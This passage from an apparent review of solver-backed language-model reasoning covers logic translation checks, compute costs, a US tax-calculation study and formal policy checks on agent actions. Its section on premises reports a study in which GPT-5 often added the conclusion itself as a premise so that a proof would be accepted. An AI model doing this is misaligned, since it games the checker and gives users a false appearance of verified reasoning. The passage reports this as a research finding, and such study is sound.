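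Singh and colleagues measured the chance that each of several methods would rate a randomly chosen correct translation above a randomly chosen faulty one. Guessing scores 0.5. Translating back scored only 0.578 on a set of 488 translations. On the main set of 950, the solver's result scored exactly 0.5 because the result was the same for correct and faulty translations.

Comparing several translations of the same text works better. If a model writes "and" four times and "or" once, the majority is right. A vote among five translations scored 0.863 on the main set. But voting can't correct a mistake the model makes every time.

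Disagreement between translations can also reveal ambiguity in the text itself. "The curious and kind are teachers" could refer to people with both qualities or to people with either. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) describes a system that translates each requirement several times, compares the results with a solver, and treats lasting disagreement as a sign of ambiguity. The solver can then produce a case on which two readings differ, such as a curious person who is not kind, and the text's author can decide whether that person should count as a teacher. Even if all the translations agree, they may all be wrong, and no program can determine whether they are without a reference.

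As a remedy, Singh and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter language model to predict the result of the equivalence test from the text and one translation. It scored 0.961 on the main set but only 0.842 on ProofWriter problems with planted errors. When they used it to decide which problems needed more attempts and which translations to trust, accuracy on a range of reasoning tasks rose from 65.5% to 76.8%. Voting among five translations alone accounted for 9.3 of those 11.3 points. The model also learned to match the reference, which may differ from what a reader would understand. On a set of disputed translations, it scored 0.907 at predicting equivalence to the reference and 0.679 at predicting how a panel of language models interpreted the text.

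Some checks work only for certain kinds of question. McGinness and Baumgartner's repair check rejects a translation when Z3 gives the same result for the query and its negation. This is sound for PrOntoQA, where every query is either true or false. For "Bob is patient", however, the check would reject the correct translation and accept the wrong one. Under the correct rule, Bob may or may not be patient, so the two results are the same. Under the "or" version, Bob must be patient, so the results differ.

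*Prove What You Can* (2026) translates each step of the reasoning separately. A language model writes the steps in English, each with the statements it rests on, and the system sends each translated step to a theorem prover. It drops the steps that the prover can't confirm, without treating them as wrong, and reports whether it validated all, some or none of the reasoning. This combines the two kinds of pipeline, since a language model draws the inferences and a conventional program checks them. A name has to stay consistent only within one step, which should help with the "Teacher" problem. But the system could now interpret the same word differently in two steps, and no program would detect it.

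Translating a model's reasoning, rather than the problem, can also change the argument being checked. *FaithformBench* (2026) distinguishes translations that make a valid step false from those that silently correct an invalid one. For example, if a model writes "Bob is curious, so he is a teacher" and the translator adds the missing premise that Bob is kind, the checker will approve an argument the model never made.

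People can also review the formal rules before anyone relies on them. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) describes a workflow for computer programs in which users can review the formal specification and a set of tests for it, and point out where the specification misdescribes the software. The paper does not call the result end-to-end verification, because some of the translations have not been proved correct.

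Reviewers are likely to notice a wrong rule more easily than a missing one. If the translator left out the rule that teachers are patient, every remaining formula would still be correct. Review is also slow. Anyone who can check seven formulas about Anne could have answered the question faster, so reviewing a rule base makes little sense unless people will use it repeatedly.

### False, missing and invented premises

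Even a perfect translation reproduces the errors in the text. If the record of Anne's age is 40 years out of date, the proof that she is patient is still valid, but its first premise is false. If the rules leave out an exception for first-year teachers, no proof check will find the omission.

Contradictory premises are easier to find because, in classical logic, they imply every statement, so a solver can prove both a claim and its negation. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, asked models to prove each conclusion true and, separately, false. Seven problems in FOLIO, a public set of logic questions in fairly natural English, turned out to have contradictory premises.

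The study's main question was whether models invent premises to get a proof accepted. GPT-5 and R1 were asked to write Lean proofs for 203 FOLIO problems and 100 from another dataset. When a model wrote the translation and the proof together, it rarely invented premises. It usually reported failure when it couldn't find a proof, and when it answered "true" or "false" it was right 94% to 98% of the time.

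Kim and colleagues then split the work into two stages. The model first translated the problem, and a second run received that translation with instructions to prove the conclusion without changing any premises. GPT-5 still added premises in 107 of 909 runs. In 59 of the 105 cases they classified, the added premise was the conclusion itself.

R1 added a premise only once, but it made mistakes in the earlier translation step. In one problem, the premise was that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the question was whether it won the most at the last summer Olympics. The problem did not include the fact that those Olympics were in Tokyo. R1 translated the premise as "the United States won the most medals at the last Olympics", which made the proof trivial. The expected answer was "true", so R1's answer was marked correct. GPT-5 translated the premise correctly but couldn't complete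 the proof. It then added the conclusion as a premise, but still reported "uncertain".

A simple program can compare the premises before and after and catch what GPT-5 did. That comparison would not reveal R1's error, and the language model that Kim and colleagues used as a judge missed it.

Separating translation from proof also lowered accuracy on FOLIO, from 85.3% to 69.9% for GPT-5 and from 86.6% to 76.4% for R1. This counts against the separation, at least when a language model does both steps. A conventional solver can't add premises, so using one for the proof step prevents GPT-5's kind of error but does nothing to prevent R1's.

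### Small models with a solver

Despite these problems, solver-backed pipelines still have some practical advantages besides their lead on long proofs. One is cost. McGinness and Baumgartner estimated how much computation their pipelines of small models and Z3 needed on PrOntoQA. A good approximation for a language model is

2 × N × n

arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters it uses for each token and n is the number of tokens it reads and writes. R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion at a time, and it averaged 1,928 tokens per problem when given just the problem. Phi4 has 14 billion parameters and needed 1,281 tokens with one worked example in its prompt:

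- R1: 2 × 37 billion × 1,928 ≈ 1.4 × 10^14
- Phi4 with Z3: 2 × 14 billion × 1,281 ≈ 3.6 × 10^13

By a more exact formula, the three small models used 18% to 24% of R1's computation and still got more answers right. With three worked examples, they used 25% to 36%. The Z3 solver added almost nothing, taking at most 10 milliseconds per problem. The small models also ran on a desktop graphics card.

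Most of the saving comes from using a smaller model. The comparison therefore leaves open whether a small reasoning-trained model could do equally well without Z3, and McGinness and Baumgartner did not test one. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that some can:

| Model | ProofWriter, alone | ProofWriter, solver | PrOntoQA, alone | PrOntoQA, solver | LogicalDeduction, alone | LogicalDeduction, solver |
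|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 90.2% | 95.0% | 95.6% | 97.6% | 86.3% | 96.0% |
| Gemma3-27B | 80.5% | 88.8% | 98.8% | 89.6% | 89.0% | 80.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 98.8% | 45.0% | 99.6% | 59.0% | 98.0% | 74.0% |

The solver raised Qwen3-32B's scores on all three tests but lowered Gemma3-27B's on two. GPT-5-nano, the smallest version of GPT-5, did very well alone, but its scores dropped drastically with the solver. Wang and colleagues conclude that open models of 14 to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, nearly match GPT-5 when they have a solver. They base this on execution accuracy, which counts only the translations that ran. Over all the questions, Qwen3-32B was still within four points of GPT-5's scores with the solver, but Gemma3-27B was about 10 to 19 points behind.

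Wang and colleagues told small versions of R1 to translate each problem into logic. The versions with 1.5 and 8 billion parameters kept trying to solve the problem in ordinary language, so almost none of their output ran. The versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters eventually reached about 90% execution accuracy. Wang and colleagues suspect that R1's training taught it to solve problems at the expense of following instructions about format.

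The approach also stops working below a certain model size. In *Adaptive LLM-Symbolic Reasoning via Dynamic Logical Solver Composition*, Xu, Beckmann and colleagues (2025) tested three models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on a mixture of logic problems, puzzles and matching patients to clinical trials. With solvers, the models got 8.0% to 26.2% right, and invalid translations caused 60% to 80% of the errors. Training them on translations by GPT-4o raised the scores to 41.0% to 59.6%, but only one model, which was specialized in code, then did better with solvers than it had done alone.

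### Calculating taxes with a solver

The tests so far use artificial problems or short passages. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2026) studies a task closer to real work, in which a system reads a description of a household and calculates its US federal tax. The 100 cases draw on nine sections of the tax code, which the dataset's creators edited to remove ambiguities. An answer counts as right only if it matches the correct amount to the nearest dollar.

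The paper compares three methods of calculating tax. In the first, a model reads the law and the case and calculates the tax itself. In the second, the model translates both into Prolog, and a conventional program runs the result. In the third, experts have already translated the law by hand, and the model translates only the facts of the case, using the hand-made translations of the five most similar cases as a guide. If the Prolog program fails or runs for more than ten seconds, the system gives no answer and refers the taxpayer to a professional.

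Jurayj and colleagues also estimated what each system's mistakes would cost. Abstaining costs $270, the average that Americans spend on filing their taxes. If the system's answer is too high, the cost is the whole overpayment. If it is too low, the cost is a penalty of 20% of the shortfall, but only when the shortfall exceeds both $5,000 and 10% of the tax due. For a household that owes $20,000, an answer of $21,000 costs $1,000, an answer of $12,000 costs $1,600, and an answer of $16,000 costs nothing.

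| Model | Method | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Calculates the tax itself | 76 | 24 | 0 | $299.11 |
| GPT-5 | Translates law and case | 53 | 13 | 34 | $122.72 |
| GPT-5 | Law translated by hand | 86 | 9 | 5 | $15.78 |
| GPT-5 | Law translated by hand, two runs must agree | 84 | 6 | 10 | $29.28 |
| GPT-4.1 | Calculates the tax itself | 48 | 52 | 0 | $532.84 |
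| GPT-4.1 | Translates law and case | 39 | 31 | 30 | $228.89 |
| GPT-4.1 | Law translated by hand | 87 | 8 | 5 | $247.99 |
| GPT-4.1 | Law translated by hand, two runs must agree | 81 | 5 | 14 | $40.08 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Calculates the tax itself | 74 | 26 | 0 | $304.29 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Translates law and case | 38 | 10 | 52 | $249.64 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Law translated by hand | 40 | 16 | 44 | $378.73 |

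When GPT-5 had to translate both the law and the case into a program, it got 23 fewer answers right than when it calculated the tax itself. The cost still fell by more than half, because the system abstained on many cases it might otherwise have got wrong. The benefit came mostly from the program's failures being visible, not from better deduction. For OpenAI's o3, however, translating both raised the number of right answers from 56 to 75.

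With the hand-translated law, GPT-5 got 86 cases right at an average cost of $15.78 per case. The paper's discussion attributes this figure to the version in which two runs must agree, but its results table lists it under the single run. Five abstentions account for $13.50 of the average, and the nine wrong answers account for only $2.28. Requiring agreement removed three of the wrong answers but left the $2.28 unchanged, so those three must have been small underestimates, which cost nothing under the formula. It also doubled the number of abstentions. The same requirement was well worth it for GPT-4.1, because a few of its errors were very expensive.

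Neither the accuracy nor the cost isolates the solver's contribution, because the best version also had a hand-made translation of the law and five solved examples, while the model that calculated the tax itself had neither. Giving GPT-5 the same examples and letting it work without Prolog would have made a fairer comparison. The models also date from 2025, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes on their own. With only 100 cases, one large error can greatly change the average, and the 90% margin of error for GPT-4.1's $247.99 is larger than the figure itself.

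The models without reasoning training often translated better. With the law already in Prolog, DeepSeek-V3 got 78 cases right, while R1, which DeepSeek built from the same base model, got 40. GPT-4.1 got 87 right and o3 got 81. Jurayj and colleagues suggest that reasoning training teaches a model to carry out the steps that Prolog would perform, when it only needs to translate. That fits what Wang and colleagues saw in the small versions of R1. The model that reasons best alone may therefore not be the best one for a solver-backed pipeline.

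The solver also makes errors easier to trace, which the scores don't measure. A taxpayer or auditor can inspect the Prolog program and find the rule or fact that produced a wrong amount, whereas a chain of thought may not show how the model got its answer.

### Rules that people review once and reuse

The tax study suggests that solver-backed pipelines make most sense when many cases fall under the same rules. Thousands of households are subject to the same tax law, so experts can translate it once, check the translation carefully and reuse it for every household. The language model then translates only the facts of each case.

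Reusing approved rules also prevents some of the errors described above. If experts had approved the rules in Anne's rule base, a later translator could not turn "and" into "or" in rule 5, and would have to use the name "Teacher" rather than invent "IsTeacher". The translator could still record that Bob is kind when the text only calls him curious. But any mistake that the reviewers miss affects every case that reuses the rules.

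People were building rule sets of this kind before language models could use them. Jurayj and colleagues mention projects to write the French tax code and Canadian policy proposals as programs, and US companies that build similar logic into consumer tax software. A newer commercial example is Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks, part of its Bedrock service for building AI applications. According to *VERAFI* (2025), the underlying method uses a language model to turn a written policy into structured rules, each stated both formally and in ordinary language. Singh and colleagues, several of whom work at Amazon Web Services, cite the checks as an example of deployed policy checking. Neither paper measures how often the checks catch or miss errors when customers use them.

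*LEANGUARD* (2026) extends the idea to AI agents. It describes a system that checks each action an agent proposes, such as a call to an outside program, before the agent can carry it out. The action must comply with a formal policy that people have reviewed, given the current state of the system and what the agent has already done. When an action fails, the system uses the failed proof to guide a correction. For example, if a shop's policy allowed refunds only within 30 days of delivery, then however the agent reasoned, it could not issue a refund on day 40.

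The guarantee depends on the policy and on the records the system treats as true. If the delivery date in the shop's database is wrong, the system can prove that a refund complies with the policy when it does not.

All of these uses rely on a conventional solver or proof checker, and none of them needs the learned-step design.
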